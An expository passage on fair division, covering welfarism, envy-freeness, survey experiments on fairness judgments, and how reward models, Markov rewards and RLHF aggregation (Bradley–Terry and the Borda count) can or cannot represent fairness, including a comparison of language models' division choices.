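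Scanlon argues that several of these conditions are already welfarist. Someone who wants to equalize resources could require that nobody's *bundle* shrink, measured by the goods in it, when there is more to divide, but they have no obvious reason to require that nobody's utility fall. They also need to know whether the goods are food, medicine or opera tickets, and the first condition excludes that information.

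Scanlon's main objection is to the fourth condition. It seems reasonable for endorphins, but it applies whenever two economies have matching utilities, whatever the goods are. Some people might enjoy crackers only with cheese, so cheese could affect the utility they get from crackers just as endorphins affect the utility of corn, but this doesn't make cheese a hidden cause of their preferences. Scanlon says the natural reason to treat all such cases alike is that only utility matters, which supporters of equal resources deny.

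According to Scanlon, Roemer concluded that a theory of justice must take account of which goods people are dividing, and Scanlon agrees. Roemer didn't conclude that we should equalize welfare. The theorem is therefore best understood as showing what happens when we leave out information about the goods. As in the theorem on welfarism, the conditions require the same answer for problems with the same utilities, even if the goods differ.

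This still leaves open whether endorphins should count. Scanlon answers by arguing from interests that people share despite their different tastes, such as food, shelter, education and the freedom to practise a religion. Anyone who proposes a list of resources must show how it serves these interests. This argument seems to justify extra help for the disabled person better than it does for the gourmet, though it doesn't give an exact rule for dividing corn.

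### When nobody can observe talent or effort

Some of these rules need little information. If the government can observe talent and output but not effort, it can compare the average output of each talent group. The less talented produce 2 on average and the others 6. Making up this difference gives Ann and Bob 8 units each and Carl and Dee 4 each, the same allocation as conditional equality with a reference effort of 2. Nobody has to report their effort, so nobody can gain by lying about it.

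If the government can observe effort and output but not talent, it can ensure that everyone gets the average output of people who work as hard as they do, plus 6 units. That gives utilities of 8 for low effort and 12 for high effort, as egalitarian-equivalence does with a reference talent of 2. The averages match the reference levels because each combination of talent and effort is equally common in this example.

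Tax authorities usually observe only what people earn. Bob and Carl both produce 3, so they must get the same amount of money, even though one has little talent and the other makes little effort. This leaves very few options:

- Under compensation, Ann must be as well off as Carl, and Bob as well off as Dee. Since Bob and Carl can't be told apart, all four must be equally well off, at 10 each.
- Under neutral reward, Ann must get as much money as Bob, and Carl as much as Dee. Since Bob and Carl get the same amount, all four must get 6 units.

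So full compensation for talent also removes every reward for effort, and full neutrality allows no compensation. Any policy in between violates both demands. For example, if the government taxes half of everyone's output and shares the proceeds equally, the utilities are 8.5 for Ann, 9.5 for Bob and Carl, and 12.5 for Dee. Ann is still worse off than Carl, who works no harder, and she receives a larger net transfer than Bob, who is no more talented.

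These calculations assume that people keep working as before. If everyone ends up equally well off whatever they produce, Bob and Dee may work less. If both cut their effort to 1, total output would fall from 16 to 8, and all four would have a utility of 8 instead of 10. Fleurbaey's view that missing data shouldn't change the moral goal applies here too. Bob still has a better claim than Carl to extra money, even if the tax office can't tell them apart.

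## What people choose in fairness experiments

Philosophers disagree about whether a disabled person has a better claim to extra resources than someone with expensive tastes who is just as badly off. Yaari and Bar-Hillel (1984), in *On Dividing Justly*, studied how other people judge such cases. Most of their respondents were young Israelis applying to the Hebrew University between 1978 and 1980. Each found a single short problem at the end of the entrance exam and had five minutes to choose the most just division from a list.

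### Needs, tastes and beliefs with the same numbers

Jones and Smith have to share 12 grapefruit and 12 avocados. Yaari and Bar-Hillel wrote three versions of the problem:

- *Needs*: Jones's body gets 100 milligrams of "vitamin F" from a grapefruit and none from an avocado. Smith's body gets 50 milligrams from either. Both men want the fruit only for the vitamin.
- *Tastes*: Jones will pay up to a dollar a pound for grapefruit and detests avocados. Smith will pay up to 50 cents a pound for either.
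- *Beliefs*: Jones believes that a grapefruit contains 100 milligrams of the vitamin and an avocado none. Smith believes that each contains 50. Nobody knows the true amounts.

The table shows what percentage of respondents chose each division. The values are in milligrams or cents, counting each fruit as a pound.

| Jones gets | Smith gets | Values (Jones, Smith) | Needs (163 people) | Tastes (122) | Beliefs (145) |
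|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 grapefruit, 6 avocados | 6 grapefruit, 6 avocados | (600, 600) | 8 | 9 | 34 |
| 6 grapefruit | 6 grapefruit, 12 avocados | (600, 900) | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 8 grapefruit | 4 grapefruit, 12 avocados | (800, 800) | **82** | 28 | **51** |
| 9 grapefruit | 3 grapefruit, 12 avocados | (900, 750) | 8 | 24 | 4 |
| 12 grapefruit | 12 avocados | (1200, 600) | 2 | **35** | 7 |

If these values are utilities, each division has the same utility vector in all three versions, so a welfarist should choose the same division each time. But a large majority of people equalized the values when the values measured needs, and the most popular choice when they measured tastes was the division with the highest total.

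A welfarist can answer that respondents may not have accepted the numbers as measures of welfare. Absorbing more of a vitamin is a fairly clear benefit, but the price a person will pay for fruit also depends on how much money they have, and respondents are told only that the two men are in the same tax bracket. In the beliefs version, the numbers don't measure any actual benefit. An equal split is the only listed division certain to give both men the same amount of vitamin whatever the fruits contain, and a third of respondents chose it.

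This answer works less well for the 51 per cent who equalized the amounts that Jones and Smith *believed* they were getting. The two beliefs can't both be true, so equalizing the believed amounts doesn't guarantee equal benefits. Haste alone doesn't explain the choice, because Yaari and Bar-Hillel also gave the problem to 44 economists and graduate students, who had several weeks to think about it, and over half of them chose the same division.

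### How far people will go to equalize

Yaari and Bar-Hillel also varied how much Smith gets from each fruit. When they lowered it from 50 milligrams to 20 in the needs version, 82 per cent of 146 respondents still equalized the vitamins, at 400 milligrams each, by giving Jones four grapefruit and Smith everything else. This was the only one of the five listed divisions in which one man would envy the other, since Jones would get 800 milligrams from Smith's bundle. So when people can compare needs directly, most will accept envy to make the benefits equal.

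People won't equalise benefits no matter how much is lost. When Smith's figure was 9.1 milligrams, equal benefits meant only about 200 milligrams each, and 38 per cent of 52 respondents chose them. Another 27 per cent preferred to give Jones 600 milligrams and Smith about 164. That choice is hard to reconcile with giving the worst off absolute priority.

Lowering the price Smith would pay to 20 cents a pound in the tastes version had nearly the opposite effect. Of 102 respondents, 6 per cent equalised the values and 47 per cent maximised the total.

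One further problem concerned only needs. Jones again needs vitamin F, which is found only in grapefruit, but now he must also have half a milligram of vitamin G, found only in avocados, to absorb each milligram of F. Smith needs only vitamin G. The possible pairs of benefits are exactly the same as in the original needs problem, yet only 37 per cent of 110 respondents chose 800 milligrams each. Slightly more, 38 per cent, chose 1,200 for Jones and 600 for Smith, which hardly anyone had chosen before. (By mistake, the list left out the division with values of 900 and 750, but few people had chosen that one originally.)

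A likely reason is that both men need avocados but only Jones needs grapefruit. The 1,200 and 600 division gives each man six avocados and gives Jones all the grapefruit. Respondents who reasoned this way divided equally only what both men needed, instead of comparing utilities. A welfarist might reply that 800 milligrams of one vitamin might not benefit Jones as much as 800 milligrams of another benefits Smith.

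### When only envy differs

It is harder to explain a preference between two divisions that give each person the same value as before. Herreiner and Puppe (2007), in *Distributing Indivisible Goods Fairly*, asked economics and law students to act as impartial arbiters and divide goods between imaginary people. One of their problems has the same structure as the example of X and Y, where everyone's utility is the same but only X is envy-free:

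| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 40 | 2 | 3 | 25 | 30 |
| Person 2 | 14 | 26 | 8 | 26 | 26 |
| Person 3 | 10 | 26 | 26 | 12 | 26 |

Person 1 gets A in both divisions. In one, person 2 gets B and D while person 3 gets C and E. In the other, person 2 gets D and E while person 3 gets B and C. Both give utilities of 40, 52 and 52, but in the second division person 1 values person 2's bundle at 55 and so envies person 2.

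*Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (Hosseini and Khanna, 2025) reports that 27.8 per cent of the students chose the envy-free division and 12.5 per cent chose the one with envy. Utilities alone don't explain this difference, because the two divisions tie on utility and would still tie if anybody's values were rescaled.

The result comes from a single problem, though, and the students had to work out a division themselves, so they could have reached the envy-free one without thinking about envy. Someone going through the goods in order would produce it by giving A to person 1, B to person 2, C to person 3, D to person 2 and E to person 3. Asking students to choose between the two divisions would be a better test.

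### Equality against efficiency and no-envy

In other problems, many students equalized utilities even when this made everybody worse off. With four goods and three people, 32.6 per cent chose a division that gave each person a utility of 45, while 28.1 per cent chose an envy-free division that gave utilities of 48, 60 and 52. The equal division failed both of the tests that economists usually combine in the theory of fair allocation, efficiency and envy-freeness, although some students may not have noticed the better division.

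People didn't always choose equality. In a problem with six goods, half of the participants chose utilities of 52, 48 and 51, and only 9.3 per cent chose 45 each. The gap between the best-off and worst-off person was 4 points in this problem and 12 in the other, so perhaps people accept a small inequality when everyone gains from it.

Herreiner and Puppe (2007) also studied what people agree on when their own money is at stake. In *Envy Freeness in Experimental Fair Division Problems*, 204 participants in Bonn bargained anonymously by computer, in pairs or groups of three. Each person had their own values for the goods, which the experimenters converted into cash at the end. A group that failed to agree within 10 or 12 minutes earned nothing for that round.

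| Share of agreements (per cent) | Pairs | Groups of three |
|---|---|---|
| Pareto efficient | 85 | 92 |
| Smallest possible gap in payoffs | 70 | 70 |
| Envy-free | 51 | 31 |

To separate envy from inequality, Herreiner and Puppe compared problems in which pairs had two obvious efficient options, one with a payoff gap of 1 and the other with a gap of 17. When the more equal option was also envy-free, 66 of 72 pairs chose it. When the less equal option was the envy-free one, 62 of 72 pairs still chose the more equal option, and 4 chose the envy-free one.

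Herreiner and Puppe conclude that envy matters, but only secondarily. Their evidence for this is thin. The reported p-value of 0.042 matches a comparison between a 66–0 split of pairs and a 62–4 split, so the result depends on four pairs. Fisher's exact test, which is more suitable for such small counts, gives about 0.12.

The design also favours equality over no-envy. Participants could see everyone's payoff in the same currency, so they could easily compare utility levels. They never used the goods, which were only a temporary substitute for money, so they had less reason to care who had which bundle. When a family divides an estate, the heirs usually have no common measure of utility and do use the goods they receive.

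### Which envy-free rent is fairest?

There are often many envy-free ways to divide rent, so an experimenter can compare divisions that are all envy-free but give people different levels of utility. Suppose Ann and Bob rent a flat for $1,000. Ann values the large room at $600 and the small one at $400, and Bob values each at $500. Spliddit collected values in this form, with each person's values adding up to the total rent, according to *Mathematical Foundations for Social Computing* (2020).

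Ann should take the large room. If she pays p dollars, her utility is 600 − p and Bob's is p − 500. She would rather have Bob's room at his price if p is above 600, and he would rather have hers at her price if p is below 500. Any rent from $500 to $600 for the large room is therefore envy-free. The total utility is always 100, but Ann gets all of it at $500, Bob gets all of it at $600, and each gets 50 at $550.

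Gal, Mash, Procaccia and Zick compared such solutions in 2016. Participants considered envy-free divisions significantly fairer if they also made the worst-off person's utility as high as possible, according to *Bridging Theory and Perception in Fair Division* (Hosseini, Kavner and colleagues, 2025). In the example, this means a rent of $550. *Multi-Apartment Rent Division* (2024) reports that Spliddit's rent calculator used an algorithm by Gal and colleagues.

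This result supports using information about both envy and utility levels. Many people think the difference between a rent of $500 and one of $550 matters, but the no-envy criterion gives no reason to prefer either. Comparing utility levels does, though utility here is measured in money, which is easier to compare than happiness.

### The wording of the question

Hosseini and colleagues also ran an experiment with 150 online workers in the United States and Canada, who imagined they were pirates sharing treasure. Each treasure had ten goods divided among four pirates. Some participants had to say whether their share was acceptable, and others could keep it or swap it for another pirate's. The experiment also varied whether participants could see the other bundles and how the other pirates valued them.

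When participants were asked whether a share was acceptable, their answers did not differ significantly between envy-free divisions and ones that only guaranteed each pirate a quarter of the total value. When participants could swap, envy-free divisions did much better. But wanting to swap is nearly the technical definition of envy, and people may want a better bundle without thinking their own is unfair. Hosseini and colleagues found that selfishness was the main reason for swapping.

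When participants could see the other pirates' valuations, they were less likely to call their own share acceptable and made fewer swaps that would benefit them at another pirate's expense. Someone whose only standard was no-envy would have ignored those valuations.

People's judgments can also depend on how a division comes about. In a 2017 study by Lee and Baykal, cited by Hosseini and colleagues, participants thought divisions they had reached through discussion were fairer than ones computed by Spliddit. In a 2019 study by Lee and others, letting people change a computed division made it seem fairer, but explaining the procedure did not. These findings fit the story of the woman in traffic court.

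### Can a survey show which division is fair?

Yaari and Bar-Hillel think we can use moral judgments as evidence to test a theory of justice. They follow Rawls's idea of *reflective equilibrium*, in which we revise our principles and our judgments about cases until they fit together. If a theory conflicts with a widespread judgment, we need to explain the conflict, but we can keep the theory if giving it up would do more harm to the rest of our views than keeping it would.

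The survey makes it harder to defend utilitarianism by claiming that it agrees with common sense, but it doesn't prove that equality is right. A utilitarian could say that the 82 per cent who equalized vitamins are mistaken, or that they are applying a rule that works well in everyday life to an unusual case.

Sometimes people don't agree on what is fair. In another of Yaari and Bar-Hillel's problems, two brothers who never speak to each other inherit $1,000, but one is sure that the estate is worth $1,200 and the other that it is worth $800. Of 62 respondents, 52 per cent gave them $500 each. The other 48 per cent gave $600 to the first brother and $400 to the second, so that each would believe he had received half. Counting answers can't settle whether it matters more that the brothers are treated equally or that they believe they are.

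Judgments may also vary between groups. Yaari and Bar-Hillel got almost the same answers to the first needs problem from economists in Israel and the United States, but economists are an unusual group. Hosseini and colleagues cite a 1984 cross-cultural comparison by Murphy-Berman and others, on dividing resources between needy and deserving people, as evidence that the principles people prefer depend on their culture. They also cite a study by Uhde and others (2020), which found that people favour different principles in the abstract than when judging concrete examples.

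### What language models choose

Hosseini and Khanna gave Herreiner and Puppe's ten problems to four language models from 2024. They asked each model for the fairest division 100 times per problem. The table shows how often the answers met each criterion, and one answer could meet several.

| Per cent of answers | Smallest gap in utilities | Envy-free | Highest minimum | Pareto efficient | Highest total |
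|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 30.7 | 43.8 | 34.4 | 45.8 | 12.4 |
| GPT-4o | 8.5 | 40.9 | 33.3 | 68.7 | 24.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7.7 | 51.1 | 24.1 | 54.1 | 17.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7.9 | 38.6 | 14.4 | 39.7 | 16.8 |
| Llama 3 70B | 6.5 | 25.8 | 13.6 | 71.0 | 36.2 |

The clearest difference is that the models rarely made utilities as equal as possible. They may have been bad at finding equal divisions rather than less concerned with equality. Giving each good to whoever values it most maximises the total, but equalising utilities requires a search through many combinations. When asked for equal utilities, Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded in at most 12 per cent of its answers to any of the four problems tested. When asked for the highest total, it succeeded in at least 85 per cent.

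Choosing from a list removes most of this difficulty, and the results changed greatly for two of the models. In the four-good problem where equality makes everyone worse off, GPT-4o had proposed the equal division once in 100 attempts. When given a list, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each chose that division more than 80 per cent of the time. Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 almost never chose equality from any of the lists.

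Hosseini and Khanna take this as a sign that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet are closer to human preferences when they choose from a list. But on some problems the models seem to favour equality more than people do. Both also chose it more than 80 per cent of the time in the six-good problem, where only 9.3 per cent of people proposed it and half preferred the division that was better for everyone. The comparison is imperfect because the people had no list to choose from.

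The answers also depended on details unrelated to fairness. When Gemini 1.5 Pro had to answer the six-good problem in a fixed format, it gave the same envy-free division 99 times out of 100. After Hosseini and Khanna shuffled the order of the goods, it gave that division 7 times. Newer models are better at this kind of calculation, so the percentages may be out of date, but it is still sensible to check whether an answer changes when the goods are reordered before treating it as a view about fairness.

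## What a single learned reward can represent

A language model's answers about fair division depend partly on how its developers trained it, often with a *reward model*, a function that gives one number to each output of an AI system. People compare pairs of outputs, and training adjusts the function until the outputs they prefer tend to get the higher numbers. Although a reward model produces a single number, as a sum of utilities does, it can take account of envy, which no ranking of utility vectors can.

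### A score for the whole allocation

Unlike a utilitarian sum, a reward model can score an allocation directly, so it can give different scores to two allocations with the same utility vector. A reward therefore isn't welfarist just because it is a single number.

For example, we could score an allocation A by its total utility minus a penalty for each unit of envy:

r(A) = Σ_i u_i(A_i) − λ Σ_i Σ_j max(u_i(A_j) − u_i(A_i), 0).

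The second part adds up how much more each person values each other person's bundle than their own, and λ is the penalty per unit of envy. In allocation Y, person 1 envies person 2 by 3 units, and nobody else envies anyone.

| Allocation | Utilities | Total | Envy | Score if λ = 1 | Score if λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | (4, 8, 8) | 20 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Y | (4, 8, 8) | 20 | 3 | 17 | 14 |
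| X, but person 2 gives r to person 1 | (4, 4, 8) | 16 | 0 | 16 | 16 |

X scores higher than Y for any positive λ. In the last row, r goes to person 1, who has no use for it, so 4 units of utility are wasted but nobody is envious. This allocation ranks below Y if λ is less than 4/3 and above it if λ is greater. Anyone who trains a reward model on comparisons like this one is choosing, explicitly or not, how much total utility to give up to reduce envy.

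This reward is continuous, so Kaplow and Shavell's objection applies to it. It also adds up different people's utilities and envy, which requires a common scale.

A reward model could learn to detect envy if the prompt lists how much each person values each good, but it can't reliably detect it from who gets what alone. A single score also doesn't show how much envy there is. If the score is total utility minus envy, 17 could mean a total of 17 with no envy or a total of 20 with 3 units of envy.

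### Trade-offs and strict priorities

Any complete and consistent ranking of finitely many outcomes can be represented by giving each outcome a score. The worst outcome can get 1, the next worst 2, and so on, with tied outcomes getting the same score.

In the three-person example, the right λ can express even a strict priority. All the values are whole numbers and the total can't exceed 20, so λ = 21 ranks every envy-free allocation above every allocation with envy. With λ = 0.01, total utility comes first and envy only breaks ties, because envy can't exceed 36 units and so the penalty stays below 1.

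This stops working when outcomes vary continuously. Suppose X and Y each also include honey worth h, shared equally among the three people, where h can be any positive number. We want to rank outcomes by total utility first and use envy to break ties.

1. For each h, X with the honey must score higher than Y with the honey, so there is a gap between the two scores.
2. A larger h means a higher total, so both scores for the larger amount must be above both scores for the smaller one. The gaps for different amounts therefore never overlap.
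3. Every gap contains a fraction, meaning one whole number divided by another. But there are more possible values of h than there are fractions, so there can't be a separate gap for each one.

No score can represent this ranking. The same argument applies to leximin when utilities vary continuously. However, a score can represent the opposite priority if we treat envy as a yes-or-no question. We can squeeze total utilities into the range from 0 to 1 and add 1 if an allocation is envy-free.

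The practical loss is probably small. A reward with a tiny λ agrees with the ranking except when two totals are almost equal.

### Why expected reward can't favour a fair lottery

Training normally aims for the highest *expected* reward. Suppose Ann and Bob have equal claims to a good they can't share, and the reward is a if Ann gets it and b if Bob does. A coin toss has an expected reward of (a + b)/2, which can't be greater than both a and b. A reward that depends only on who gets the good therefore can't represent Diamond's view that the toss is better than giving the good directly to either person.

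At best the toss ties. If the rewards are 0.501 and 0.500, expected reward is highest when Ann gets the good every time. (Developers usually also penalise a language model for moving too far from its earlier behaviour. This leaves some randomness in its answers, but not for the sake of fairness.)

The problem disappears if the reward model scores both who has the good and how the decision came about, as in Broome's solution. A reward model could learn the distinction from a record of the whole decision, but not from the final allocation alone.

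### Rewards added up step by step

In *reinforcement learning*, an agent repeatedly observes the state of its surroundings, chooses an action and receives a reward. Its *policy* is its rule for choosing actions. The reward is usually *Markov*, meaning it depends only on the current state and action. The agent tries to maximise the expected sum of its rewards, where each step of delay multiplies a reward's weight by a discount factor γ.

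Suppose an agent gives away one cake on Monday and another on Tuesday, each to Ann or Bob, and the state records only the day. We want the two fair plans, which give each person one cake, to tie for best, and the two unfair plans, which give one person both cakes, to do worse. No Markov reward can achieve this. The fair plans together include each of the four possible gifts (either day's cake to either person) once, and so do the unfair plans, so both pairs have the same combined reward. If the fair plans tie for best, neither unfair plan can score higher, so both must tie with them.

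Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, used an example with this structure to show that some tasks have no Markov reward. Another of their examples is the task of always moving in the same direction on a grid, whichever direction that is. They also drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting they tried, some of the sets had no suitable reward.

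An agent can still learn to share the cakes. If it gets a reward of 1 for giving Monday's cake to Ann and 1 for giving Tuesday's to Bob, that plan is the only optimal one. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, show that a Markov reward can make any one policy optimal if the policy involves no randomness and depends only on the current state. They argue that a reward should also rank imperfect policies correctly, because training often fails to find the best policy in a complex environment.

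*The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) gives the exact condition under which a Markov reward can represent preferences between policies. The preferences must satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms of expected utility and a fifth called *temporal γ-indifference*. Roughly, the fifth axiom requires the difference between two futures to matter γ times as much if another step comes first, whatever happens in that step. Preferences for fairness over time often violate this axiom, because whether Ann or Bob should get Tuesday's cake depends on who got Monday's.

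Rewards of this kind are also poorly suited to representing what somebody *could* have done. Skalse and Abate give the example of requiring that an agent always be able to return to where it started. They prove that Markov rewards typically can't express such requirements. This matters for people who value freedom, since a record of where a person went doesn't show whether she could have gone elsewhere.

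### One reward per person

Multi-objective reinforcement learning can keep a separate reward for each person and combine the totals with a welfare function, such as Nash welfare or the minimum. *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Peng and colleagues, 2023) gives the hypothetical example of a logistics company whose agent maximises completed deliveries. Service to some places gets worse, and when engineers raise the rewards for those places, the agent neglects others. Any weighted sum of the rewards can leave somebody out in this way.

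Skalse and Abate prove that a single Markov reward can reproduce a ranking of policies based on several rewards only if the ranking comes from a weighted sum of them. It can't reproduce a maximin ranking except in special cases, such as when one person is never better off than anyone else under any policy. They compare this result to Harsanyi's 1955 theorem that if a society follows expected utility theory and is indifferent whenever all its members are, it must rank outcomes by a weighted sum of their utilities.

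Welfare functions cause difficulty because the best action depends on what people already have. Siddique, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning*, give an example with a welfare function that puts more weight on the lower total. Suppose the weights are 2 and 1, and the agent can give one point to either of two people. If they have 10 and 2, giving the point to the second person results in a welfare of 2 × 3 + 10 = 16, while giving it to the first results in 2 × 2 + 11 = 15. If they have 2 and 10, the point should go to the first person. An agent that observes only the current state can't tell these situations apart.

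The remedy is to add everyone's running totals to the state and make each reward equal to the increase in welfare at that step. The rewards then add up to the final welfare, apart from a constant. In the cake example, the agent would know on Tuesday who already had a cake.

This maximises *expected welfare*. Siddique and colleagues say their aim is a different one, the *welfare of expected totals*, but they treat the two as equivalent. They are the same when nothing is left to chance, but a coin toss separates them:

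| | Possible totals | Expected welfare | Welfare of expected totals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | (1, 0) or (0, 1) | 1 | 1.5 |
| Certain result | (0.4, 0.4) | 1.2 | 1.2 |

The certain result scores higher on expected welfare, but the toss scores higher on the welfare of expected totals. Fan and colleagues choose expected welfare because, under the other measure, a policy can count as fair even though it treats somebody unfairly every time. Someone who agrees with Diamond will prefer that measure, since fair chances count towards it.

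Tu, Adulyasak and Delage (2026), in *Fair Policy Optimization in Major-Minor Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Processes*, also apply welfare functions to expected totals. One application is a platform that sets taxi fares and moves drivers around New York. They prove that if the participants are identical, it is enough to maximise the platform's reward plus the participants' average reward, using only policies that ignore who is who. Randomly shuffling the drivers' roles turns any policy that favours some of them into one that gives each driver the average expected total. The welfare functions they use never rank this equal split below the original, though some drivers may still do badly in a given year.

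The experimental evidence for these methods is mixed. Siddique and colleagues adjusted the choices of agents that they had already trained to maximise a plain sum. In a simulation with two endangered species, this increased the smaller population and reduced inequality. In one with four patches of crops, it did little for the worst-off crop:

| Agent (PPO algorithm) | Total reward | Lowest crop reward |
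|---|---|---|
| Trained on the sum | 700 | 0.01 |
| Trained on the sum, then adjusted | 804 | 0.03 |
| Trained on the welfare function | 483 | 52 |

With two other training algorithms, neither method raised the lowest crop reward above 0.3. These tests also measure balance between objectives, not between people with claims. Reuel and Ma (2024), in *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning*, note that researchers use the same principles for both kinds of balance.

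Fan and colleagues prove that, under standard assumptions, no efficient algorithm can get arbitrarily close to the highest expected Nash welfare. Their proof uses an agent that hands out goods one at a time, so its task is the same as dividing indivisible goods.

Giving an agent one reward per person restores the utility vector, but not how each person values the others' bundles. In the example of X and Y, an agent that hands out the five goods gets reward totals of (4, 8, 8) under either allocation, so every welfare function scores the two equally. A single reward with an envy penalty distinguishes them, so one number for the whole allocation can reflect information that the three per-person totals leave out.

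To use a stepwise reward that also penalises envy, the agent would have to keep nine running totals, one for each person's valuation of each bundle. When it gave good p to person 2, for example, it would add 4 to person 1's valuation of person 2's bundle and 4 to person 2's own valuation of it. With additive values, it could then calculate how much each gift changes envy.

### Envy between users of the same system

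Envy can arise when an agent divides goods or when a system gives different things to different users, but not between people who all get the same thing. A reward model that scores one person's answer without knowing what anyone else received can't compare the two.

*Envy-Free Classification* (Balcan, Noothigattu and colleagues, 2018) applies no-envy to systems that assign people outcomes such as advertisements or credit card offers, possibly at random. It requires that nobody have a higher expected utility from another person's lottery over outcomes than from their own. Bob's card might have a higher annual fee than Alice's, but he doesn't envy her if his card's benefits suit him better. He also doesn't envy her if he wouldn't qualify for her card, but this is less reassuring because the rule about who qualifies could itself be unfair.

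Any number of people can have the same card, so a company could always avoid envy by offering everyone their favourite. The problem is interesting only because a different assignment may make the company more money. Balcan and colleagues show that randomising can help, because a random mixture of a profitable assignment that causes envy and one in which people much prefer their own offers to each other's may be free of envy.

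If a system can assign offers in any way at all, one that causes no envy among a sample of people may still cause a lot among everyone else, unless the sample is enormous. In one worst case, where each person is described by q numbers, a sample of 4^q/2 people isn't enough. For ten numbers, that is over 500,000 people. A much smaller sample is enough if the system is a mixture of simple rules from a limited family.

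In practice, the company also has to find out what people would think of each other's outcomes. *Online certification of preference-based fairness for personalized recommender systems* (Do, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2021) describes an audit that sometimes shows a user the recommendations that another user would have received. If the user reliably responds better to these than to their own, there is envy. The audit limits how much worse a user's recommendations can get while it runs. The auditor must also check that the audit doesn't reveal private information about other users.

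Comparing every user with every other user would take too long on a large platform, so Do and colleagues use a weaker guarantee. In their experiments, the audit tested each of 41 users against the recommendations of 75 other people. If the system passes, we can be 95 per cent confident that at least 90 per cent of users noticeably envy no more than a tenth of the others. These sample sizes don't depend on how many users the platform has.

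Do and colleagues also compared giving users their best recommendations with penalising differences in utility between users. They used music-listening data from Last.fm and film ratings from MovieLens, and an algorithm filled in the missing preferences.

| | Total utility | Users with noticeable envy (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| Last.fm, best recommendations | 1,726 | 0 |
| Last.fm, differences penalised | 1,552 | 61 |
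| MovieLens, best recommendations | 1,761 | 0 |
| MovieLens, differences penalised | 1,671 | 13 |

Recommendations aren't scarce, so giving one user a worse playlist doesn't improve anyone else's. To equalise utilities, the system has to give worse recommendations to people who are easy to please, and they may then prefer another user's. These figures are a poor guide to cases where people compete for a limited supply.

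Recommendations can pass an envy audit without being good. When Do and colleagues used a very simple model that recommended the same popular items to everyone, there was no envy. Envy appeared when a slightly better model personalised the recommendations imperfectly, and declined once the model was detailed enough to capture people's tastes.

*Towards Reward Fairness in RLHF* (Ouyang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) applies the vocabulary of fair division to a different problem. It treats rewards as the resource to divide, mostly between types of data such as long and short answers. For each pair of answers, its method calculates how much higher the reward model scores the preferred one, and encourages these gaps to be equal. On one of the paper's measures, gaps of 3 and 1 score 0.8, while gaps of 2 and 2 score the maximum of 1. This may help with a reward model that favours long answers, but nobody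 receives these rewards, so equalising them doesn't address whether one person would prefer what another got.

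## What is lost when many people's comparisons train one reward

A reward model can account for envy or need only if its training data include information about them. The data usually consist of comparisons from many people, which developers merge into one dataset without recording who made each one. The merged dataset lacks facts about individuals that even a utility vector contains.

### From comparisons to a score

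An annotator reads a prompt and two responses, y and z, and says which response is better. The *Bradley–Terry model*, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, assumes that every response has a score r, and that the chance of somebody preferring y to z is

1 / (1 + e^(−(r(y) − r(z)))).

Equal scores give a chance of one half, a gap of 1 gives 73 per cent, and a gap of 2 gives 88 per cent. Training looks for the scores that make the annotators' actual choices most probable. It does this by minimizing the total, over all comparisons, of

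log(1 + e^(−(r(winner) − r(loser)))).

Developers then train the language model to produce responses with high scores, with the usual penalty for changing its behaviour too much. According to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), in the ideal case the new probability of a response is proportional to its old probability times e^(βr), where a larger β means a weaker penalty. A large β can make the model almost always choose a response that only a slim majority prefers. If 51 per cent of people prefer y to z, the gap in scores is 0.04. If the two responses were equally likely before training, a β of 100 makes the model choose y over z 98 per cent of the time.

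The formula treats disagreement as noise. When 60 per cent of labels favour y, it gives the same reward whether each person has a 60 per cent chance of choosing y or 60 per cent of people always choose it.

### Why the score follows the Borda count

If there are unlimited data and each response can have any score, the fitted scores rank responses by their average chance of being preferred to a random alternative. The Borda rule gives the same ranking, since an option's Borda points count how often voters place it above the others.

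For the proof, let p(y, z) be the share of people who prefer y to z. Each comparison uses two responses drawn at random from the same distribution, and a response compared with itself counts as a tie.

1. Raise r(y) slightly and leave the other scores alone. For each z, the loss changes in proportion to the predicted share of people who prefer y to z, minus the actual share p(y, z).
2. At the minimum, these changes must average out to zero. So y's average predicted chance of winning equals its average actual chance, which is its Borda score B(y).
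3. For a response with score t, the average predicted chance of winning is f(t), the average of 1/(1 + e^(−(t − r(z)))) over all z. The function f is the same for every response, and it rises with t.
4. Since B(y) = f(r(y)), a response has a higher reward than another exactly when it has a higher Borda score.

(The proof needs a minimum with finite scores. If everybody preferred y to everything else, the loss would keep falling as r(y) rose.)

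Halpern and colleagues trace the equation in step 2 to a 1929 paper by the mathematician Ernst Zermelo on ranking tournament players. Anand Siththaranjan, Cassidy Laidlaw and Dylan Hadfield-Menell brought the result into research on training from human feedback. They use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects a label but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who gave the label.

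Suppose 60 per cent of people rank three responses a, b, c and 40 per cent rank them b, c, a. Response a beats each of the others 60 per cent of the time. Response b beats a only 40 per cent of the time but always beats c, so it wins 70 per cent of its comparisons on average. A reward model fitted to these comparisons assigns 0 to a, about 0.3 to b and about −1.2 to c. The model therefore predicts that 58 per cent of people prefer b to a, when only 40 per cent do.

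This ranking is defensible, because b is nobody's last choice and a is the last choice of 40 per cent. Halpern and colleagues note that the Borda rule favours widely acceptable responses, and that critics think this rewards blandness. Either way, using the Borda rule means choosing one voting rule over others. An and Du (2026) point out in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* that developers can make this choice while trying to stay neutral.

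Small decisions about the data can also change which rule the ranking follows. Many developers replace each pair's labels with the majority's choice before they fit the reward. The ranking then follows the Copeland rule, which counts how many majority contests each response wins, and response a comes first.

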